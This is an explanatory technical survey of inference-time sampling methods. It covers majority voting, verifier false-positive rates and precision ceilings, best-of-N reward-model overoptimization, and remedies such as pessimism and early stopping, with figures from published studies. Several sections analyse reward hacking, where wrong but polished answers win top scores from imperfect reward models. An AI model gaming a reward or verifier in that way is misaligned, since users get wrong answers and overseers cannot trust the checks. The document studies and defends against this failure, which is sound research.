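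Power sampling can make a majority vote return the wrong answer, because it favors the most likely individual attempts, whereas a vote adds up all the attempts that reach the same answer. Suppose that a model can reach the correct answer through three different solutions, each with a probability of 10%, and that its single most likely attempt, at 14%, is wrong. The other 56% consists of rare attempts with different wrong answers. The correct answer leads by 30% to 14%. Raising each attempt's probability to the fourth power and rescaling leaves the rare attempts with almost no probability, the correct answer with 44% and the leading wrong answer with 56%. A single attempt is now more likely to be correct, and coverage is higher for any number of candidates, but a large vote will return the wrong answer.

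Yang and colleagues measured this effect on competition mathematics problems. For a typical problem, sharpening raised the total probability of correct answers from 0.433 to 0.464, but lowered the correct answer's margin over the most likely wrong answer from +0.132 to −0.072.

They then compared final scores for three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on three benchmarks, using eight attempts per problem. Sharpening lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations, including all six in mathematics and physics, where they chose the answer by vote. For code, they used a measure of similarity between whole responses instead. In the worst case, the score fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% from the first attempt alone.

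These scores come from reweighting eight ordinary attempts rather than drawing new ones from the sharpened distribution. With so few attempts, a single high-probability one can outweigh the other seven, so the procedure may come close to just picking that attempt's answer. The drops are therefore stronger evidence against this way of weighting votes than against power sampling with many fresh candidates.

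Their fix ranks the attempts at each problem by likelihood and gives the higher-ranked ones extra weight, up to a cap. It beat a plain vote in five of the nine combinations, by at most 1.5 points, tied in one, and lost in the other three by at most 1.0 point. It removes most of the damage but hardly raises the limit of voting.

### When a vote is still a good choice

Voting makes sense when there is no reliable verifier, answers are short enough to compare, and the correct answer is usually the most common one. It needs nothing beyond the sampled candidates. It is also more robust than best-of-N with a reward model, because a wrong answer has to be frequent to win, while in best-of-N a single wrong candidate can win with an undeserved high score.

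A user can test whether the third condition holds by counting how often the most common answer is right on a small set of problems with known answers. The number of attempts per problem should match the size of the vote they plan to use, because accuracy can easily change direction as votes are added.

The user also doesn't have to fix the number of candidates in advance. Komiyama and colleagues draw one candidate at a time and estimate, after each, how strongly the votes so far support the leading answer as the model's most common one, leaving some probability for answers that haven't appeared yet. Sampling stops when the evidence passes a threshold or the budget runs out. Three matching answers in a row may be enough, but sampling continues longer when the vote is close. This rule saves the most samples on problems where the model answers consistently, even if it is consistently wrong.

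## What limit does a verifier that accepts some wrong answers set?

A correct answer that turns up once in a hundred attempts will usually lose a vote, but a verifier can still pick it out because the verifier judges each answer separately. With a perfect verifier, the success rate equals coverage. But most verifiers accept some wrong answers, so the success rate levels off as samples are added.

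### Deriving the ceiling

On a single problem, the outcome depends on the solve rate p and on two properties of the verifier. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. On any draw, the verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability

a = TPR × p,

and it accepts a candidate of either kind with probability

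s = a + FPR × (1 − p).

Rejection sampling succeeds on draw k if the verifier rejects the first k − 1 candidates and then accepts a correct one. This has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding it up for k = 1 to N gives the success rate with at most N candidates:

S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar proves that the same formula holds for a system that draws all N candidates and submits one at random from those the verifier accepts. The factor in brackets is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the probability that an accepted candidate is correct. It doesn't depend on N, so it sets an upper limit on the probability of success, called the precision ceiling.

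The table shows what happens with a fairly good verifier, which accepts 95% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones.

| Candidates (N) | Coverage, p = 0.3 | Success, p = 0.3 | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Success, p = 0.01 | Wrong answer handed in, p = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 28.5% | 1% | 0.95% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 87.2% | 9.6% | 7.3% | 38.2% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 89.1% | 63.4% | 16.1% | 83.7% |
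| 500 | over 99.99% | 89.1% | 99.3% | 16.1% | 83.9% |

On the harder problem, 500 candidates almost certainly include a correct one, but about 495 are wrong. The verifier accepts 5% of the wrong ones, or about 25, along with the five or so correct ones. The last column shows that the system usually returns nothing when it has one candidate, but nearly always returns an answer, usually a wrong one, when it has 100.

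The ceiling is easier to remember as odds:

odds that an accepted candidate is correct = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR.

This verifier multiplies the odds by 19, which is plenty when p = 0.3 but far too little when p = 0.01. At p = 0.001, the ceiling is under 2%. Raising the ceiling to 90% at p = 0.01 would require a verifier that multiplies the odds by 891, which means an FPR of about 0.1%. So problems with a small p, where repeated sampling raises coverage most, also need the most accurate verifier. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same calculation to training data. When developers keep the solutions that pass a check, the share of wrong ones rises as the generator gets weaker.

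Rejecting correct answers does much less harm than accepting wrong ones. If a verifier rejects half of the correct candidates but never accepts a wrong one, the ceiling is still 100%, though the system needs about twice as many samples. The ceiling does drop if the verifier rejects every correct answer the generator can produce for some problem.

The ceiling also matters less when N is small. Iyengar shows that false positives reduce the success rate by at most N × FPR, which is one percentage point for ten candidates and an FPR of 0.1%. Drawing more candidates after the first acceptance doesn't help, so the system can stop there. In Iyengar's simulations with programming-contest problems, stopping early gave about the same success rate as a fixed number of draws and used 5–25% less compute.

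### Can a weak model catch up with a strong one?

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether many calls to a cheap model could replace one call to an expensive model. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, with the few unit tests that come with each task as the verifier. They then checked whether the accepted programs were correct by running them on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which contain many more tests for the same tasks. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.

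The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the extended tests. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A weak model's program did so but also cut off each number's decimal part. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

A weak model can match a single attempt by a strong one only if its precision ceiling is at least as high as the strong model's solve rate. Several models had ceilings below GPT-4o's solve rate, so even unlimited sampling would not have let them match one GPT-4o attempt.

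How far below they fall is less certain. Much of the effect comes from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks that Stroebl and colleagues analyzed, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. Some weak models produced no accepted program for some tasks, so their ceilings on those tasks are unknown. The extended tests can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an inspection of MBPP programs that pass the original tests but fail the extended ones. Only about half of the inspected programs were wrong.

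Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models become more capable. The FPR in the formula above is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Iyengar reanalyzed Stroebl and colleagues' HumanEval data in October 2026 and found that this second share rises with capability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

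Both findings can be true because strong models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, a weak model solves 10% of tasks with an FPR of 1.5%, and a strong model solves 85% with an FPR of 31%. Then 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with only 5% of the strong model's, even though the tests miss nearly a third of the strong model's errors.

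For verifiers that give scores, part of the rise in FPR comes from where the user sets the threshold. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's wrong answers to mathematics problems with those of the 8B version. With the same threshold for both, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar instead set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the count dropped to 9, which is what chance would give. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong. A user can correct for this by measuring the verifier again whenever the generator changes. Unit tests only pass or fail, so they have no threshold to adjust.

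When a prompted language model does the checking, its false positive rate (FPR) can rise greatly as the model writing the solutions gets stronger. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions to mathematics problems written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, while a strong model that slips early tends to build a consistent, well-structured argument for the wrong answer.

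A better verifier makes a weak generator more useful than Stroebl and colleagues' results suggest. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. Across whole datasets, filtering usually closed 30–50% of the gap between a weak and a strong model. Zhou and colleagues also describe a case where a weak generator with a strong verifier matched a strong generator alone and used fewer tokens. A weak model can catch up only if the highest accuracy it can reach with the verifier exceeds the strong model's solve rate, and a better verifier raises that limit.

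### How good are the checks people use?

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for many kinds of verifiers. The table lists the rates for two of these kinds, along with the ceilings the formula gives for them.

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Ceiling, p = 0.3 | Ceiling, p = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model checking MATH-500 answers | 16.2% | 33.6% | 52% | 2.5% |
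| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 93% | 23% |

The reward model rejects more than twice as many correct answers, yet its ceiling is much higher. Its FPR may be underestimated, though, because that study used artificially corrupted answers as its wrong answers. Many verifiers in the survey also compare the candidate with a reference answer, which a user with a new question doesn't have.

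A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to a false positive rate of zero, but it guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. If that statement is a bad translation of the original problem, a valid proof can support a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that automatically translates answers into Lean before proving them, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepts are correct.

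For software, the limit depends heavily on what counts as correct. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed the tests were incorrect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applied a stricter standard in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who wrote them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

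That share already allows for the maintainers' strictness. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were only poorly written. METR notes that the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would, and that better prompting might fix many of the faults. The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Each agent made only one attempt per issue. Sampling until a patch passes would mostly add patches for harder issues, where one that passes is more likely to be wrong.

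### When a wrong answer costs something

A success rate treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, even if the wrong answer is a program with a hidden security flaw. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and no answer earns nothing. Each draw then has an expected value of a − c(s − a), which is positive only if

a/s > c/(1 + c).

If a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a correct one earns, sampling gains points on average only when the precision ceiling is above 80%. The earlier example with p = 0.3 meets this condition, since its ceiling is 89%. With p = 0.01, sampling loses points on average even when a wrong answer loses only a fifth as many points as a correct one earns.

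If draws are free and the problem's difficulty is known, the user should therefore either keep sampling until the verifier accepts something or not sample at all. In practice the difficulty is unknown, and each rejection is evidence that the problem is hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two types of task, easy and hard. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they use a solve rate of 87% on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, with easy tasks making up 58% of the set. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. These values give the following results.

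| Attempt | Chance that it ends the search with a correct answer | Chance that it ends the search with a wrong answer | Highest cost c at which it is worth making |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.62 |

The first attempt solves most of the easy tasks, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, two attempts are best. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does more than 5.1 times as much, the model is not worth using.

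The real data show the same pattern. Stroebl and colleagues drew up to 200 programs per HumanEval task, repeated the search 1,000 times in random order and ignored the cost of computing. With c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. The best number depends on the model as well as the penalty for a wrong answer. The share of wrong answers rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, which made many more attempts worthwhile for the Code Llama models when the penalty was low. They found no intuitive reason for the difference.

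### Choosing how strict to be

A reward model or a prompted language model can score each candidate, and the user chooses the threshold for accepting one. A stricter threshold lowers both the FPR and the TPR. The verifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. It runs from the lower left, where the verifier accepts almost nothing, to the upper right, where it accepts everything.

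Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that the accuracy of rejection sampling on a given question depends only on the solve rate and this curve. Their version keeps drawing until a candidate passes, so its accuracy is a/s at the chosen threshold, and it takes 1/s draws on average. A larger compute budget allows a stricter threshold, which takes more draws to pass. The ceiling can therefore rise with the budget when the verifier gives scores.

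How far it can rise depends on the strict end of the curve. The next table compares two invented verifiers on a question with p = 0.3.

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted, A | Average draws, A | Accuracy, A | Correct answers accepted, B | Average draws, B | Accuracy, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 30% | 100% | 1 | 30% |
| 50% | 100% | 1.5 | 46% | 100% | 1.5 | 46% |
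| 5% | 10% | 15 | 46% | 70% | 4.1 | 86% |
| 1% | 2% | 77 | 46% | 14% | 20 | 86% |

Both verifiers reject the worst half of the wrong answers equally well. Verifier A can't distinguish the rest from correct answers, so a stricter threshold only makes the search longer. Verifier B can distinguish most of them, and its accuracy rises to 86% before it also levels off. The limit follows from the odds formula, with TPR/FPR replaced by the slope of the ROC curve at its lower left end, which is 2 for A and 14 for B. Accuracy can approach 100% only if that slope is infinite or if some threshold accepts correct answers and no wrong ones.

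Best-of-N has the same limit as rejection sampling, because the highest score among very many candidates is one that only the strictest thresholds accept. At equal average compute, rejection sampling does at least as well if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it gets steadily flatter from left to right. Its advantage is that it stops as soon as the verifier accepts an answer. If each draw is correct with probability p = 0.3 and the verifier is perfect, rejection sampling finds a correct answer after 3.3 draws on average, while best-of-four always uses four draws and succeeds only 76% of the time. If the curve isn't concave, best-of-N can get worse as N grows. Best-of-N's practical advantages are that its compute is fixed in advance and all its candidates can run in parallel.

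Dorner and colleagues checked these results on GSM8K and MATH-500, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator. They had larger Qwen3 models rate each answer from 0 to 10 five times and used the average as its score. Rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of candidates, but best-of-N caught up as that number grew.

The best threshold for accepting an answer depends on how many attempts the user can make. Iyengar examined a language model that judged patches from a software agent. With a single attempt per issue, accepting only patches that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because this rejected some correct patches and there were no other attempts to replace them. Iyengar's planning method selected no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

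### Why early results don't reveal the limit

Verifiers A and B would look equally good in a test with a budget of 1.5 draws per question. Dorner and colleagues prove that, whatever accuracy a system shows at small budgets, the results are consistent with both a verifier whose accuracy approaches 100% with more compute and one whose accuracy approaches zero. If the ROC curve is concave, more compute can't make rejection sampling less accurate, but accuracy may still stop improving at once or keep rising to 100%. They saw a mild case on GSM8K, where the accuracy achieved with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and a 32-billion-parameter one was the same at small budgets but differed at larger ones.

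The proof applies to forecasts made from accuracy alone. A forecaster who also measures the verifier's error rates can do better, at least when the verifier only accepts or rejects. Iyengar estimated p, TPR and FPR from 32 attempts per problem and used the success formula to predict results for up to 8,192 candidates. With a simulated verifier, the predictions were off by 1.9 percentage points on average. A power law fitted to the early success rates was off by 7.6 points and kept rising past the ceiling. With real unit tests on programming-contest problems, the formula's advantage was much smaller, with an error of 2.1 points compared with 2.8 for the power law.

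A small FPR is hard to measure, and the ceiling on hard problems depends most on the FPR when it is small. A verifier with an FPR of 1% would correctly reject all 300 wrong answers in a trial 5% of the time, so a trial with that result can't rule out a rate close to 1%. With p = 0.01 and a TPR of 95%, an FPR of 1% gives a ceiling of 49%, while an FPR of 0.1% gives 91%. A trial with 1,000 wrong answers would usually distinguish these two rates, because the verifier would accept about ten wrong answers at the higher rate and about one at the lower. The answers need reliable labels and should come from the generator the system will use, on the kind of problem it will face.

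## When does picking the highest-scored sample make answers worse?

Dorner and colleagues showed that, with some verifiers, best-of-N becomes less accurate as N grows. Best-of-N returns only the highest-scored candidate, so its accuracy depends on how often the verifier gives its top scores to wrong answers.

### The winning score is usually too high

Suppose 100 candidates are all equally good, and the verifier's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average, because it belongs to the candidate with the largest error in its favor. With 1,000 candidates, it will be about 3.2 points too high. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and it arises because picking the highest estimate partly means picking the largest overestimate. It happens even if the verifier is right on average about every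 candidate.

Real candidates differ in quality, so a high score is partly deserved. If quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a candidate that scores s points above average is better than average by an expected

s × V_quality / (V_quality + V_noise),

where V stands for the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The table gives averages for the case where both variances are 1.

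| Candidates (N) | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Best true quality in the pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between the winner's score and its quality widens as N grows, but its quality also keeps rising. Noise of this kind makes sampling less efficient but doesn't make the answers worse. When answers do get worse, the cause is something else, such as systematic errors on unusual candidates or noise with extreme outliers.

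### How far can best-of-N go before quality falls?

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough quality judgments from people would have been far too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those comparisons. Finally, they picked the candidate response with the highest proxy score and checked its gold score. As the number of candidates grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

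They plotted the results against the distance between the handed-in responses and the generator's ordinary ones. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely a response has become. For best-of-N it follows from the ranks alone. Let u be the share of the generator's responses that score below a given response. For an ordinary response, u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. For the best of N, its density is N·u^(N−1), since the other N − 1 candidates must all score lower. The average of ln u under that density is −1/N, so

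KL = ln N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

This is exact if no two candidates tie and an upper bound otherwise. It grows very slowly, from 1.4 at N = 10 to 5.9 at 1,000 and 10 at 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score fitted the curve

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows so slowly, the way down is long. If the peak comes at 100 candidates, the formula puts the return to zero at about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with up to 60,000.

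The paper links α to noise, which reduces the gain from each step, and β mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

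The gold standard was also a reward model, with the same architecture as the proxies, so these curves don't reflect its mistakes about what people want. Quality as judged by people could start to decline earlier than these curves show.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of training data affects the result. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, with M comparisons, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of ln M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, and the largest of 2M normally distributed values lies only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average.

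The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in the experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N is close to ln N − 1, the rule also implies that the number of candidates worth drawing grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

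### Averages decide early, extremes decide late

For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano and colleagues explain the rise and fall without referring to distance. Best-of-N succeeds exactly when the highest score among the correct candidates beats the highest among the wrong ones. Whether increasing N makes this more likely depends on different features of the scores when N is small than when it is large.

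Start with two candidates. Let q be the probability that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one. Compared with a single attempt, the success rate changes by

p² + 2p(1 − p)q − p = p(1 − p)(2q − 1),

so a second candidate helps if q is above one half. For normally distributed scores, that means the correct candidates have the higher average.

With thousands of candidates, only the top scores affect which answer is picked. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). The second term grows without limit as n increases, so the group of answers with the larger spread eventually produces the highest score, whatever the averages are. If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher average does.

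Combining the two conditions gives four phases. The last column lists the share of cases that fell in each phase when Yano and colleagues used current reward models to score Brown and colleagues' samples.

| Higher average score | Larger spread | Success rate as N grows | Share of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Correct | Rises toward 100% | 18% |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises, then falls toward 0% | 71% |
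| Wrong | Correct | Falls, then rises toward 100% | 1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Falls toward 0% | 10% |

Reward hacking, in the second row, is by far the most common case. A likely reason is that wrong answers vary more than correct ones. Some are obvious nonsense and score very low, while others look polished and score very high. Pass/fail unit tests give all accepted candidates the same score, so with them success levels off at the precision ceiling instead of falling.

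Even in the first row, the verifier's mistakes slow progress. The chance of failure falls roughly as a power of N, rather than exponentially as it would with a perfect verifier.

### The crossover scale

In the reward-hacking phase, one can estimate when the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one. Write μ_c and σ_c for the mean and standard deviation of the correct candidates' scores, and μ_w and σ_w for those of the wrong ones. The two maxima are level when

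μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n).

Solving for the square root gives √(2 ln n) = (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w − σ_c), and therefore

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the correct candidates' average score is 1 point higher and the wrong candidates' standard deviation is 0.25 points larger, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. If the standard deviation is instead 0.5 points larger, n* falls to e², or about 7. Doubling the difference in spread divides the logarithm of n* by four, so small errors in measuring the scores can change n* greatly.

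The next table gives success rates for these two cases, calculated from the full distributions, with p = 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1 for the correct candidates' scores.

| Candidates (N) | Success, wrong scores with standard deviation 1.25 | Success, wrong scores with standard deviation 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 6 | 50% | 44% |
| 16 | 54% | 41% |
| 64 | 55% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 10% |
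| 3,000 | 43% | 5% |

The value n* is roughly the number of candidates at which the top scores of correct and wrong answers are level, which isn't necessarily the best number to sample. At that point, best-of-N is close to a coin toss between a correct and a wrong answer, and the success rate may have peaked at a much smaller N. In the first case, it peaks at about 35 candidates, almost a hundred times fewer than n*. In the second, it peaks at six, close to the n* of seven given by the formula. Yano and colleagues report good agreement between n* and the best N in their own simulations, but the first case shows that the two don't always agree.

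Even in the reward-hacking phase, the decline may not start until N is impractically large. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the tested reward models, average accuracy rose from 33.5% with 32 candidates to 39.5% with 8,192, and was still rising. Putting that model's average scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH problems into the formula gives an n* of about 25,000. This is only a rough guide, since each problem has its own n* and real scores are often skewed rather than normally distributed.

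### Why a small average error is no protection

A reward model can be very accurate on average and still make best-of-N pick worthless answers. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the generator's best answers have a quality of 0.9. The reward model scores everything correctly except one kind of worthless response, which it scores 1.0 and which the generator produces once in 2,500 attempts. The reward model's mean squared error is only 0.0004, but a worthless response wins whenever the pool contains one. The chance of that is 4% with 100 candidates, 63% with 2,500 and 98% with 10,000.

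Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general bound on regret, which is the difference in true quality between a good reference answer and the one the system hands in. On a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constant factors, the regret of best-of-N is at most

C × ln(1/ε)/N + ε√N,

once N is large enough compared with C. Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary responses, and C measures how rare good answers are. If the reference is a random correct answer, C is 1/p.

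The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, for the reason in the example. If responses with a total probability of 1/N each have an error of size e, they add only e²/N to the mean squared error, so e can be as large as ε√N without raising the average above ε². With N candidates, the system will probably draw at least one of those responses.

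Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the regret does grow this way, up to logarithmic factors. With the best choice of N, the guaranteed regret shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), again ignoring logarithmic factors. Making the reward model eight times as accurate therefore cuts the guaranteed regret to a quarter, while the best possible selection rule would cut it to an eighth. Users rarely know the best N, which can differ between questions.

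These are worst cases. For tasks where answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the best possible guarantee, so the main danger is drawing too many candidates.

Submitting several answers instead of one helps only a little. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) study a system that may submit k answers and succeeds if any of them is right. The worst-case regret of best-of-N is then at least proportional to ε√(N/k), until this bound reaches a constant. Submitting four answers instead of one halves the bound, but quadrupling the number of candidates, N, doubles it again.

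### Limiting trust in high scores

One remedy is pessimism, which means trusting a high score less when little evidence supports it. Huang and colleagues do this with a rule that sets a threshold and returns a candidate with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds that threshold, instead of always returning the top candidate. This limits how much the rule can raise the probability of any one response, regardless of how many candidates it draws. If the limit is a factor of 20, the system returns the worthless response from the example at most 0.8% of the time.

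They tested the rule with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, and a budget of 8,192 candidates. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate on GSM8K than a single attempt, in relative terms, while the pessimistic rule was 0.9% more accurate. With the strongest, best-of-N gained slightly more than the pessimistic rule, 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The reported results are for the best value of the setting that controls how cautious the rule is. The ideal value depends on C and ε, which users seldom know.

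A second form of pessimism lowers the scores themselves. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary responses. The network predicts poorly when a response is unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract its prediction error from the score. The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with up to 512 candidates. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, followed by the accuracy at 512.

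| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The network was trained only on GSM8K, but the penalty also helped on MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On those two sets, choosing the most ordinary response without using the reward model worked best, so adding the reward model's scores made the selection worse. The strength of the penalty mattered less. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 candidates was 80–81% for the three highest of the six weights tested.

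Part of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model gave its highest score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it from first place to 996th out of 1,000. On a different question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th place to first. Scores on MATH-500 were also very low, although a smaller model from the same family got 27% in a single attempt in Bay and Yearick's data, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct but in the wrong format. The method assumes that unusual responses are the ones the reward model scores too highly. Unusual but correct solutions get the same penalty, which could lower accuracy on hard problems.

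### Votes first, scores second

Di and colleagues' remedy, best-of-majority, removes every answer whose share of the candidates is below a threshold and then picks the remaining answer with the highest average score. A rare response with an undeserved high score can no longer win. This works because, by the earlier argument about errors, the reward model's error on an answer with a probability of at least t is at most ε/√t, a limit that doesn't grow with N.

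Di and colleagues drew 500 candidates per MATH-500 problem from Qwen3-4B and scored them with AceMath-7B-RM. Best-of-N got 83.6% of the problems right, a majority vote got 86.4%, and best-of-majority got between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on its vote threshold. The best threshold was 1.5%, which requires an answer to get at least eight of the 500 votes. It beat the majority vote by only five problems out of 500, and the true advantage may be smaller because the thresholds were compared on the same problems. On problems from the 2024 AIME, best-of-N's accuracy tended to fall as the number of candidates rose from 100 to 2,000, while best-of-majority's stayed about level.

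The theory behind the method assumes a single correct answer that the generator gives often enough to pass the threshold. The ideal threshold is three quarters of that answer's probability, which users don't know. The method also loses best-of-N's advantage over voting on the hardest problems, because it discards rare answers, including a correct one that appears once in a thousand attempts.

### Stopping before the decline

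Another option is to stop sampling before wrong answers start getting the highest scores. Yano and colleagues' method does this without needing correct answers to learn from. As the candidates come in, it fits two overlapping normal curves to their scores and treats the group with the higher average as correct. If the other group has the larger spread, it calculates n* and stops once it has drawn at least n* candidates, with a minimum of 32.

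They compared it with ordinary best-of-N at a budget of 8,192 candidates. The last two columns cover only the problems where reward hacking occurred.

| Reward model | Accuracy, all problems: best-of-N | With early stopping | Samples saved | Accuracy, hacked problems: best-of-N | With early stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 28% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
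| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 32% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

The method cuts the number of samples by more than a quarter with little or no loss of overall accuracy, but it prevents only part of the damage. On the hacked problems, best-of-N with just 32 candidates got 15.7% right with the first reward model and 19.0% with the second. Stopping at n* may often be too late, since the success rate can peak well before then.

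The method also assumes that the scores form two roughly normal groups and that correct answers score higher on average. The second assumption failed in 11% of cases. This usually did no harm, because the group with the higher average also had the larger spread, so the rule never stopped the search. In 1.4% of cases, the rule could stop a search that would have recovered with more candidates. Requiring a difference of at least 1 point between the two averages reduces that share to 0.4%, but the rule then applies to 57% of cases instead of 71%.

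## What does bandit theory say about noisy evaluations?

Averaging repeated evaluations reduces a verifier's random errors, so a user must decide how many times to evaluate each candidate. Statisticians study this kind of decision as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player faces a row of slot machines, called arms. Each arm pays out at random around its own fixed average, and the player can learn about that average only by pulling the arm.

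Here an arm is a candidate answer, and a pull is one noisy evaluation of it, such as a grade from a language model. In the classic bandit problem, the player tries to maximize the total reward from all pulls. When the goal is to choose an answer, only the final choice matters, and this version of the problem is called best-arm identification.

### Why small differences are expensive to detect

Suppose a single evaluation of a candidate has variance σ². The sum of n independent evaluations has variance nσ², so their average has variance nσ²/n² = σ²/n. The typical error of the average, called the standard error, is the square root of this, σ/√n.

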